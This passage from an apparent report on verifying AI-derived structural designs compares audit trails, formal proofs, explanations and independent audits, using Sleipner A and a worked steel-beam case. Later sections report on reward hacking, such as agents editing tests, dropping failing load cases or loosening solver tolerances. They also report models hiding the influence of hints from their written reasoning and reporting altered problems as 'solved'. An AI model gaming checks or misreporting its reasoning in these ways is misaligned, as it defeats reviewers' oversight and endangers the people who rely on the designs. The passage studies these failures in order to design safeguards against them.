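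The system's audit trail contained the solver input files, logs of its steps and a digital fingerprint of each file that would reveal any later change. When the panel questioned a number, the team could use the trail to find the calculation that had produced it, without looking inside the language model.

This is good evidence that experts can judge an AI-derived design without a model explanation. But the panel first asked about the design rationale, and its members had not worked on the design, so the approval also relied on much of what supporters of explanation and of audit want.

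The researchers also claim that their system's internal score can predict such approvals, but they have little evidence for this. They submitted one design, which scored 91 against a threshold of 85 and then changed during the review. They submitted no design that scored below 85, so nobody knows whether the society would have rejected one. Steel use and unit cost make up 55% of the score and fatigue life only 15%, though the system checks the structural limits separately.

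Approval in principle covers only the concept. People still have to do the detailed design and oversee construction, because the system produces no weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans. Breaking waves and some other extreme effects need wave-tank tests or simulations that take a great deal of computing. Setting up the tools and calibrating the score took about three person-months of engineering. The language model's decisions can vary from run to run, so Yu and colleagues recommend several runs with fixed software versions before anyone submits a design to a regulator. They would hold the submitting engineer accountable.

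### What a proof settles

Software can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A controller that reads two 32-bit numbers can receive 2⁶⁴ combinations, and trying every one at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years. A formal proof can cover all of them at once by showing logically that no input can make the program break a stated rule, such as "the relief valve opens whenever the pressure exceeds 10 bar".

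In mathematics, a result can be checked regardless of its origin. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an AI system writes a proof in that form, nobody has to trust the system or know how it found the steps. Proof checkers can also settle cases that human reviewers cannot. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it for proof checkers and completed the checked version in 2014.

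Engineers can treat AI-written code the same way. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes FORGE, a system in which a language model drafts the software and conventional tools check it against requirements that the developer wrote. The same tools handled all three case studies without special code for any of them. Aviation regulators have a way to consider such results, since the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods.

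The FORGE paper presents its results only as evidence towards certification, which would also require tool qualification, independence and a check that the requirements are right. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one piece of proving software, explains that aviation projects would have to qualify the software before relying on its results unchecked, and might have to requalify it after each release that changed what it can do.

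Specifying the requirements is the harder problem. The Kepler conjecture can be stated in one sentence whose meaning mathematicians agree on, but there is no agreed formal statement of "the roof must be safe." Even a perfect proof that a pressure vessel's valve opens at 10 bar doesn't make the vessel safe if it bursts at 8 bar.

The wing-spar segment in Tan's case study shows how easily a specification can miss something. Tan fixed the acceptance rules before the AI system wrote the program for the spar's geometry. The geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. A solver then computed the stresses, dividing the spar into ever smaller pieces. The rules required a stress to be low enough and to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine divisions.

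Tan expected an unreliable peak where the solver's model clamps the spar at its root, so the rules excluded that region. But the highest remaining stress in the flange was at the opposite end, where the load enters, and the rules made no provision for a peak there. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals as the pieces became smaller. The aluminium yields at 469, so anyone checking only the size of the stress would have passed it. The automatic evaluation did not pass it, because the stress had not settled, and left the decision to a human. The rules were incomplete even though an engineer had approved them, but because they were fixed in advance, nobody could quietly adjust them to get a pass.

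One way to find such gaps is to have several teams write the requirements separately and then compare them, as the National Academies suggest for systems that contain machine learning. If two engineers list the loads on the gymnasium and only one includes drifting snow, they can spot the omission before anyone designs a truss. They would miss it if both had left out drifting snow because they learned from the same incomplete textbook.

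### Sleipner A

One objection to relying on calculation is the loss of the Sleipner A gas platform's concrete base in a Norwegian fjord. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering it into the water so that they could float the deck over it when a wall gave way. The base sank and the cells imploded, at a total cost of about $700 million.

*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) was co-written by two engineers who had analysed the failure for the firm that designed the base. The wall belonged to one of the small triangular spaces, open at the top and filled with water, where the cells met.

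| Height of water pressing on the wall | Metres |
|---|---|
| Expected during the operation | 70 |
| Required strength, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
| Strength according to the concrete code's formula | 120 |
| Strength according to the analysis after the accident | 62 |
| Height at which the wall failed | About 65 |

The solver's model of the platform was too coarse around the triangular spaces and understated the shear force in their walls by 47%. The formula in the Norwegian concrete code also overstated how much shear the walls could resist. Structural engineers check that the factored loads do not exceed the factored resistance, Σ γᵢQᵢ ≤ φR, and these errors made the left side too small and the right side too large. Ivar (1997), of the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, also blames the solver but names the arrangement of the reinforcing steel as the second error. The two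 accounts are compatible, since the wall could have held back about 20 metres more water if the steel links that resist shear had continued further up.

The designers' software examined several thousand places under several hundred load cases and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because of the two errors, it did not select the ends of these walls. The project's formal quality assurance also missed them.

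An AI-derived platform checked with the same solver and formula would also have passed. A second team using the same program, an equally coarse model and the same code would probably have repeated the mistake. When a standard accepts a calculation as evidence, it therefore matters whether the check shares assumptions with the design, because a second solver run with the same mistake adds little evidence.

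People who favour evidence about the product can reply that better evidence, such as a finer model or a load test on one wall, would have exposed the weakness, whereas the designers' explanation of the wall would have included the same wrong shear force. The lost gas was worth perhaps $1 million a day, so the engineers did not wait for corrected software. They designed the replacement with the hand methods of twenty years earlier, and it was ready to receive its deck in April 1993.

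Collins and colleagues recommend always doing simple hand calculations, both to check the computer and to improve the engineers' understanding of the design. The second reason supports explanation, because an engineer who can picture how the water pressure reaches the ends of the wall has some idea where to distrust the solver's results.

### Designs that exploit the check

The Sleipner designers did not know about the flaws in their software. An AI system rewarded for passing a check may find and exploit such flaws without anyone intending it, a behavior AI researchers call reward hacking.

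Shape optimisers were producing designs that scored well because of solver errors long before language models existed. An optimiser that divides a part into small squares and can fill or empty each one often produces a checkerboard of solid squares that touch only at their corners. This pattern scores well because simple solver models greatly overstate its stiffness, but real metal joined only at the corners would be useless. Engineers now add a filter to suppress checkerboards, and the wind-foundation system has one.

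Agents built on language models can cheat in many more ways. Coding agents have sometimes passed software tests by editing the tests or by writing code that just returns the expected answers. An agent that runs its own structural analysis could drop a load case that the design fails, or choose a coarser model. The wind-foundation system can loosen the solver's tolerance when a calculation does not converge. Engineers do this too, often for good reasons, and the system chooses from a fixed list of corrections. But an agent whose only goal was to pass could keep loosening the tolerance until it did.

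Even an honest search makes a weak check weaker. Suppose a check wrongly passes one bad design in every thousand. An engineer who submits three bad designs has about a 0.3% chance of getting one through. If an agent tries 2,000 bad designs and the check's mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The agent will then present that design as its solution.

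The usual remedy is to deny the designer access to the final check. In Tan's study, the AI system could not see the checking program or any later results, and it had at most three attempts. Digital fingerprints of 61 files confirmed afterwards that the rules, material data and main tools had not changed. Before the run, Tan had tried the check on 32 test cases, including deliberately damaged versions of a good design, and it gave the expected result each time. A stricter approach would add a final test that the AI system had never used during its search, such as a check with a different solver or a physical load test.

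However, people use AI to explore thousands of designs, and a limit of three attempts rules that out. A regulator could instead allow unlimited attempts against an internal check and very few against the final one. The wind-foundation project worked roughly this way, with an automatic score that took little computation for every candidate and a single submission to the classification society.

### When the check itself relies on machine learning

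Testing is least reliable for products that contain machine learning. The National Academies find that such components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. One system meant to tell bears from dogs had learned to look for snow in the background. Formal proof does not yet help much because its methods do not scale to large neural networks. Developers must therefore rely on testing, but the tests are valid only if the data contain every important kind of variation, which nobody can confirm before the system goes into use. The National Academies committee therefore wants better explanation tools to reveal when a model has learned a coincidence. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology argues that AI methods differ so much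 from those that safety standards recommend that developers will need other kinds of safety argument.

These findings concern AI that runs inside a product. They give no reason to doubt a load test on a steel truss, because the truss's strength does not depend on training data. They do apply to a surrogate model that an engineer uses to assess the truss. If all the model's training examples had evenly spread snow, it could give a badly wrong stress for a roof with snow on only one half, and test cases drawn from the same examples would not reveal the error.

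The National Academies also want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving authorities to investigate after accidents. A standard that applied this to AI-derived designs would have to specify which evidence counts. For the gymnasium, it could allow a solver analysis that includes uneven and drifting snow, but allow a surrogate's prediction only if someone had qualified the surrogate for that kind of truss and load.

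## What each rule would require for one steel beam

A solver analysis can include every load and still give an incorrect result if the engineer is wrong about what holds the structure in place. The example below is invented, but it uses a real steel section and real formulas.

A British school wants a library above its music rooms. An AI agent designing the floor proposes steel beams that span 12 metres and sit 2.5 metres apart. Each beam is an I-shaped 457×191×67 section in S355 steel. The numbers give its approximate depth and width in millimetres and its mass in kilograms per metre. S355 steel yields, or starts to stretch permanently, at a stress of 355 newtons per square millimetre. Each beam is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and can bend freely between them. The supports also stop its ends from twisting.

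The agent reports that the load uses 70% of the beam's strength. This is correct if the floor stops the top of the beam from moving sideways. Timber joists run across the beams, and the agent assumed that the builder will fix them to the steel. But in the architect's drawings, the joists lie loose on rubber strips, which keep the noise of the music rooms out of the library.

### How the agent arrives at 70%

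The floor and the beam itself weigh 4 kN per metre of beam, and the design allows another 10 kN per metre for people, furniture and books. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, set the load factor γ at 1.35 for permanent load and 1.5 for imposed load:

1.35 × 4 + 1.5 × 10 = 20.4 kN/m

The bending moment measures how strongly this load bends the beam. It is greatest at mid-span:

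M = wL²/8 = 20.4 × 12² / 8 = 367 kNm

The beam's two flanges, the horizontal plates of the I, do most of the work of resisting the moment. The load compresses the top flange and stretches the bottom one. The cross-section reaches its limit when all its steel has yielded, at a moment equal to the yield stress times the plastic section modulus. This modulus depends on how much steel the section contains and how far the steel lies from the middle. Stahlwerk Thüringen's *British universal beams*, a steelmaker's table of sections, gives it as 1,471 cm³, or 1,471,000 mm³:

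355 × 1,471,000 = 522 million N·mm = 522 kNm

367 / 522 = 70%

SCI's *Introduction to resistance tables* gives the British safety factor on the strength of a cross-section as 1.0, so no further deduction is needed. British Steel's *Universal beams (UB)* (2026) lists a slightly larger modulus of 1,481 cm³, which gives 526 kNm, and the result still rounds to 70%.

### If nothing holds the top flange

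The compressed top flange of a long beam can bow sideways, like a plastic ruler when you press its ends together. The stretched bottom flange tends to stay straight, so the beam twists as it bows. Engineers call this lateral torsional buckling, and it can happen at a much lower bending moment than yielding does.

The elastic critical moment is the moment at which a perfectly straight beam would buckle in this way. For an evenly loaded beam, Access Steel's *NCCI* (2008), a guidance note for users of the Eurocodes, gives a formula that simplifies to:

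M_cr = C₁ × (π²EI_z / L²) × √(I_w/I_z + L²GI_t / (π²EI_z))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for this beam |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Allowance for how the moment varies along the beam | 1.127 |
| E | Stiffness of steel when stretched or compressed | 210,000 N/mm² |
| G | Stiffness of steel in shear | 80,770 N/mm² |
| L | Distance between points that cannot move sideways | 12,000 mm |
| I_z | How well the shape resists sideways bending | 1,452 cm⁴ |
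| I_t | How well the shape resists twisting | 37.54 cm⁴ |
| I_w | How well the flanges resist bending in opposite directions as the beam twists | 703.8 × 10⁹ mm⁶ |

The last three values come from Stahlwerk Thüringen's table. The first bracket works out at 209 kN. The two terms under the root are about 48,500 and 145,100 mm², and the root of their sum is 440 mm, or 0.44 m. The critical moment is therefore:

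M_cr = 1.127 × 209 × 0.44 = 104 kNm

The design moment of 367 kNm is three and a half times the critical moment. Real beams are never perfectly straight, and under the rules for rolled sections in *Stability of Steel Beams and Columns* (Gardner, 2011), an engineer may not count on more than the critical moment. The critical moment falls to 82 kNm if the load sits on the top flange and moves sideways with it. Gardner does not expect this with normal floors, but a floor on loose rubber strips is somewhat unusual.

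Friction between the joists and the beam would probably help a little, but Gardner advises against relying on it alone and recommends a positive connection such as bolts or screws. The connection does not have to be very strong. The steel code of the Hong Kong Buildings Department (2011) requires the floor to be able to supply a sideways force of 2.5% of the compression in the flange. The flanges are 0.44 metres apart, so the compression is about 367 / 0.44 = 833 kN, and 2.5% of that is 21 kN, roughly the weight of two tonnes. The joists must pass this force to something stiff, such as a masonry wall, because if they only tie the beams to each other, all the beams can buckle together in one direction.

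The mistake would be hard to see on site. The permanent load alone produces a moment of 4 × 12² / 8 = 72 kNm, which is below the critical moment, so the beam would stand while the builders finished the library. If friction gave no help, the beam would reach its critical moment of 104 kNm at a total load of 5.8 kN/m. That leaves only 1.8 kN/m for people and books, less than a fifth of what the school asked for.

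The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it skipped the check for lateral torsional buckling. A worked example in Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* does this check as a separate step, after finding that the load uses 48% of the cross-section's strength. An engineer may skip the step when the floor holds the flange along its whole length, as many floors do, but the floor in this case does not.

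### What a duty to explain would produce

If a standard required a model explanation, the toolmaker might use SHAP to divide the credit for the choice of beam among the inputs. The span and the imposed load would probably receive most of it, which agrees with mechanics. The assumption about the floor would receive none if every beam used for comparison also had a fixed floor, because that input never changed. The explanation would then look sensible to the reviewer even though it left out the dangerous input.

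A design rationale could be just as unhelpful. The engineer might write that the load produces a moment of 367 kNm, that the section can resist 522 kNm, and that a lighter section would leave too little margin. Every statement is true and a reviewer could follow them all. A rationale that also lists assumptions would have to state that the joists hold the top flange along its full length. A reviewer who has seen the architect's drawings would know that this is wrong, but one who has not would probably accept it, since it is true of many other floors.

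An audit trail would show what the agent entered into its tools. If the design program requires the distance between sideways restraints, the trail would contain a zero where it should contain 12 metres. That is enough to find the error, but it would be one entry among perhaps thousands for the whole building. If the program's default is a fixed floor, there might be no entry at all. The trail would be far more useful if it marked which values came from the brief and which the agent supplied itself.

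### What the engineer who seals it would produce

With no special rule for AI, the school would receive the usual sealed drawings and calculations. The engineer in responsible charge should ask what holds the top flange before sealing a 12-metre beam, and a competent engineer usually would, but the documents would not have to show whether anyone had asked.

North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce AI output would add less than it appears to. An engineer with a calculator can reproduce the agent's four figures (20.4 kN/m, 367 kNm, 522 kNm and 70%) in a few minutes. The results match because the engineer starts from the same inputs and the same assumption. The match could even do harm if it persuades the engineer that the beam is safe.

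An engineer who reproduced the design from the school's brief would have to decide independently what the floor does. A standard that requires reproduction would therefore need to specify the starting point.

### What calculation, test and proof would produce

A basic solver run treats the beam as a line that bends up and down, and leaves out sideways movement. It would give a peak stress of 283 N/mm², below the yield stress of 355 N/mm². If the standard accepted this run as verification of the agent's output, the agent would not need tool qualification either.

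The solver's output would also show that the beam sags by 44 mm under the imposed load, or 1/274 of its span. A reviewer might object, because British engineers commonly allow no more than 1/360 above a plaster ceiling. The agent could respond with a deeper beam, the 533×210×82, which sags by only 27 mm. That would correct a real fault, but the library would still be unsafe, because the deeper beam's critical moment without a fixed floor is still only 150 kNm, against a design moment of about 371 kNm with the extra weight.

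A buckling analysis is a separate solver run that finds the load at which the beam would suddenly move sideways and twist. With the top flange free, it should give about 104 kNm. But someone has to specify which points cannot move. Access Steel's guidance requires such an analysis to account for the restraint conditions, and if the agent builds the model with a fixed floor, the analysis will show no problem.

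Laboratory tests and formal proofs can have the same weakness. The calculation assumes a fixed floor, so a laboratory might load the beam in a frame that guides its top flange, and the beam would pass. A formal proof could correctly show that the moment stays within 522 kNm for every load up to the design value, but 522 kNm is the wrong limit for this building. Loading the finished library floor with weights could reveal the error, but by then the school would have paid for the floor, and the test might make it collapse.

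### What an independent audit would produce

The result of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor receives. An auditor who receives only the agent's calculations might check the factors, the moment and the section table, and then sign. This would amount to a better-qualified person reproducing the calculations a second time.

An auditor who starts from the brief and drawings has to work out how the floor meets the steel before choosing a formula. The architect's section through the floor shows rubber strips and no bolts, so the auditor would take the full 12 metres as the distance between restraints and find that the beam fails. Once the auditor knows that distance, they may not need to work through the formula, because the British industry's "Blue Book", described on SteelConstruction.info's *SCI P363 Steel building design*, contains tables of how much standard steel members can resist.

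Even this audit could fail. If the drawings showed the joists but not how they attach to the beam, the auditor might assume ordinary screws, as the agent did. The architect could also add the rubber strips after the audit, when the music teacher complains about noise. The auditor's report would then be correct only for the earlier design.

### One entry about the floor

Several of these rules would work if somebody wrote down the assumption about the floor and compared it with the building. Under Access Steel's guidance, a buckling analysis must take into account the section's geometry, its resistance to warping, the height at which the load acts, and the restraint. The first two are the same for every 457×191×67 beam, and an engineer can look them up in a steelmaker's table. The other two depend on the building, so the engineer can find them only in the drawings or on site.

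A standard could therefore require an entry like this for every beam:

| Assumption | Where it came from | Drawing that shows it | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor holds the top flange along its full length | Supplied by the AI agent | None found | Nobody yet |

A reader can see the error in the third column without knowing how the agent works. An architect who later wanted to add rubber strips could also see that the beam depends on a fixed floor, and a site inspector would know to look for bolts.

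Asking the agent to list its assumptions would not be enough, because it may leave out one that it made by default. A fixed list of questions for each type of member is safer, since a blank answer is easy to notice. But the list covers only the assumptions its writers thought of, and an unusual structure may depend on others. Someone could also fill in the third column with the number of a drawing they never opened.

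For the library beam, the rules compare as follows.

| Document required | Person responsible | Is the error caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | Toolmaker or design firm | Probably missed, because the assumption about the floor never varied |
| Design rationale with reasons only | Designing engineer | Missed |
| Design rationale with assumptions and drawing references | Designing engineer, with a reviewer to compare them | Caught if the reviewer looks at the floor drawing |
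| Audit trail | Design firm | Caught only if the restraint was recorded and someone checks that entry |
| Reproduction from the agent's inputs | Engineer who seals the design | Missed |
| Sealed drawings and calculations, with no special rule | Engineer in responsible charge | Caught if the engineer asks what holds the top flange |
| Solver run for stress and sag | Designing engineer | Missed, though the sag may lead to a deeper beam |
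| Buckling analysis | Designing engineer | Caught if the solver model leaves the flange free; missed if it includes a fixed floor |
| Audit of the calculations alone | Independent auditor | Probably missed |
| Audit from the brief and drawings | Independent auditor | Caught if the drawings show the loose joists |

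## Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

The library beam is a single invented case, so it cannot show how often explanations help reviewers find errors. Researchers can measure this by giving some people an AI system's answers with explanations and giving others the same answers without them. If explanations help, the people who have them should reject more of the wrong answers. They should also accept about as many of the right ones, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every answer.

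Experiments that give engineers flawed AI-derived designs, with and without explanations, are hard to find. Most researchers have tested members of the public on everyday tasks, and explanations have often helped less than their proponents expected.

### Apartment prices, reviews and exam questions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw how the model calculated it, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

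Anyone who could see the $350,000 had the clue they needed. Yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The researchers suspect that information overload from the model's numbers kept people from noticing that the apartment was odd. Two results fit that idea. Seeing the calculation did no harm in the one experiment where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, the harm disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

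Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. They chose questions on which the AI system was about as accurate as people, so participants could not do well just by copying it. Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a sentence or two of reasons.

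On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by human experts did not significantly improve accuracy either. When the AI system was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of its mistakes on those reviews by themselves.

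These experiments are fairly typical of their time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, explanations from the AI system made no significant difference to how well people performed with it.

### Newer studies

The same three researchers have since had AI agents carry out an updated analysis, which seems to contradict the earlier result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People improved more with AI help in experiments where the AI system gave explanations than in experiments where it didn't. But the two groups of experiments may also have differed in their tasks or participants, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

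It also measures overall performance, which can improve even if people catch no more errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show how. They asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode about 38% to 40% of the wrong advice whether or not they had explanations. The effect on accuracy of following more of the correct advice is:

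0.75 × (74.6 − 69.9) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

A study that reported only this gain would make explanations look useful for checking, although these reviewers missed about as many errors as before.

Mishra and colleagues also told some participants the system's two separate conclusions, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, even though the researchers had designed the study so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the conclusions disagreed, people ignored the disagreement. An engineer could make the same mistake with the library beam, where the agent's calculation and its written reasons would agree because both assume that the floor holds the top flange.

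The effect of an explanation depends partly on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before they saw the AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The experienced group switched to the wrong suggestion more often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart. A standard therefore can't assume that an explanation that works for one kind of reviewer will work for another.

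The most encouraging recent result comes from fact-checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI system's verdict. Participants who read these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than participants who had none, so the explanations avoided the harm that Bansal and colleagues found. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment on about 200 people, quotes a participant who could sometimes spot errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. Across the whole group, however, the explanations did not significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice.

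The studies' results are mixed, and a survey cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found the same inconsistency. Explanations fairly often make people agree with an AI system more, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How attribution methods work, and why they disagree

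Some of the highlighted phrases in the beer reviews came from an attribution method, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, for example, starts from a comparison case and averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Another common method, integrated gradients, changes all the inputs together in many tiny steps and adds up each input's contribution across the steps.

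For a surrogate that predicts the airflow around a car, these methods can map the regions that most affect the predicted drag. A version of SHAP can do this for hundreds of millions of points, according to Vinuesa and colleagues. An aerodynamicist would expect the car's wake to stand out on the map.

However, two explanation methods can give very different accounts of the same output. Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak stress in a wheel hub with a thin rim and a large bolt hole. The rim causes a stress of 180 megapascals in one place, and the hole causes 178 in another. The surrogate correctly predicts the larger of the two, 180. In the comparison hub, the stress in both places is 100, so each method has to divide the difference of 80 megapascals between the rim and the hole.

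SHAP averages the results of changing the rim and the hole in both orders. If the rim changes first, the peak rises by 80 and the hole then adds nothing. If the hole changes first, the peak rises by 78 and the rim then adds only 2. The average is 41 for the rim and 39 for the hole. Integrated gradients changes both together. At every step the stress is slightly higher at the rim than at the hole, so only the rim affects the peak and the whole increase is attributed to it.

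| Method | Credit to the rim (MPa) | Credit to the hole (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 41 | 39 |
| Integrated gradients | 80 | 0 |

Neither method is wrong. Both start from the same hub and account for all 80 megapascals, but they divide that total by different rules. An engineer who saw only the second result might thicken the rim and be surprised that the peak fell only to 178 megapascals. The attribution also depends on the comparison hub. If that hub already had the large hole, even SHAP would attribute 2 megapascals to the rim and none to the hole.

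Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that such methods often give conflicting results for the same model and case. A standard that required only "a model explanation" would therefore let a toolmaker choose the method and comparison that made its product look most sensible. A reviewer also could not tell from either row of the table whether the surrogate had left out a load, such as the sideways force on the hub when the car turns.

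### Reasons that language models write

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary engineering terms, which are much easier to use than a table of credits. But the model generates those reasons too, and they may not describe what led to its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasons do not mention it, the reasons are incomplete.

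*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a language model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation, but an analysis of its internal workings found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Models also sometimes write down a wrong step, correct it without showing the correction, and reach the right answer.

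Something similar could happen with the library. Suppose the architect mentions in an email to the agent that a beam about 450 mm deep "should be fine". The agent might then assume a fixed floor because that makes such a beam pass, and leave the email out of its written calculation.

Estimates of how often models leave out such influences vary widely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason at length mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates of faithful reasoning, but they depend on the scoring method. The rate was 69.7% with an AI judge and 82.6% with another automated method.

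Many current models write a long private chain of reasoning before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models that had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in its visible answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. An auditor who could read the private reasoning would often learn more than one who had only the explanation written for the user.

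These tests used exam-style questions, so the rates may not apply to design work. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, how much a model's written steps affect its answer depends on how hard the task is. A model does not need the steps when it can recall the answer, but it may well depend on them to work through a long structural calculation.

Training can also make a model's written reasons less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without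 that pressure, that share stayed about the same.

If a standard required explanations and toolmakers trained their models to write ones that reviewers approve of, the models could learn to leave out the awkward parts without changing how they design.

### Checking the reasons against physics

Supporters of mandatory explanation can reasonably reply that a reviewer can check a design rationale without trusting the model that wrote it. Suppose an agent writes that the gymnasium's central diagonals can be thin because snow lies evenly on the roof. Whether or not this reasoning influenced the agent's choice, an engineer can test it by applying the snow load to only half of the roof, find a shear of 22.5 kN at mid-span, and reject the truss.

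Yang and Wang (2026) provide some support for this in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave 14 language models 30 engineering mechanics problems, each in a valid version and a version made impossible by changing a number or an assumption. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version adds a gauge reading that shows it moving down by 2.84 mm.

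| Model | What it wrote about the left end | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The end should lift, which contradicts the gauge | Cannot solve |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The gauge is inconsistent with the end lifting | Solved, with numbers that ignore the gauge |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The gauge confirms that the end stays in contact | Solved, with numbers for full contact |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The end clearly remains in contact | Solved, with numbers based on the gauge |

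Fable 5.1 and two other recent models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies identified the flaw, but in 11 the model solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Five of those 11 corrections appeared only in the prose. Software that read only the status would have passed these problems along, but an engineer who read the reasons could have stopped them.

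Sonnet 5's reason is wrong but still useful to a reviewer because it is a definite claim about the beam. An engineer can calculate whether the end lifts and see that the claim is false. The study included no human reviewers, so it shows that the replies contained useful information, but not that people would have used it. AI raters classified the replies, and eight of the 12 failures involved this kind of beam.

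A rationale also covers the parts of a design where language models seem to make the most errors. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) examined the failures of three models, now outdated, on engineering design tasks. Purely computational errors were rare, at 9% or less. The other failures included missing engineering knowledge, broken constraints, invented content, and textbook solutions that did not suit the task. Reviewers would miss most of these if they only redid the arithmetic, but might find them by comparing the stated assumptions with the brief.

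The reply is weaker when the rationale omits something, such as the library floor, because the reviewer has no claim to check. A fixed list of questions for each type of member would help most in those cases.

### How far these results apply to engineers

Engineers have several advantages over the participants in these experiments. People in the study by Bansal and colleagues spent about 17 seconds on each review and earned five cents for each correct answer. An engineer may have hours, a solver and a set of drawings, and could lose their licence over a missed error. The ability to check is probably the most important advantage. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ability to verify a claim predicts people's reliance on AI better than receiving an explanation does. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically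 on wrong answers. Engineers should be better than most people at noticing such inconsistencies in a calculation.

Other differences make an engineer's job harder. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on 16% of the beer and book reviews and 35% of the law questions, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. An engineer might approve fifty sound trusses before seeing a bad one, and might not learn for years that it was bad. The engineer would be tempted to stop reading the rationales closely, which is an example of automation bias.

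Software developers already review AI-written code, and many do not read it closely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers. Only a quarter said they checked all of an AI system's code line by line before running it, and almost all (99.1%) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Developers who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (correlation −0.53). The data are self-reported, and careful readers may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that an explanation will do little good if nobody reads the work it explains. The ten practitioners Shah and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations, but the interviews did not test whether explanations would expose more errors.

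### What the evidence supports requiring

The evidence does little to support attaching a model explanation to every design. Such explanations can make reviewers more trusting, and different methods can produce different explanations for the same output. Explanations are more useful to people testing the tool itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model added $350,000 per bathroom, and they used this to work out which apartments it would misprice. An engineer qualifying a surrogate model that predicts stress is in much the same position, with time to look for failures, so a standard could reasonably require model explanations at that stage.

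These experiments did not test whether an audit trail helps reviewers catch errors. But the research on hints gives a reason to include an AI agent's private reasoning in the trail where the toolmaker makes it available. An auditor could search that reasoning for influences missing from the agent's final answer. Finding none should not reassure the auditor, since models' private reasoning often omits such influences too.

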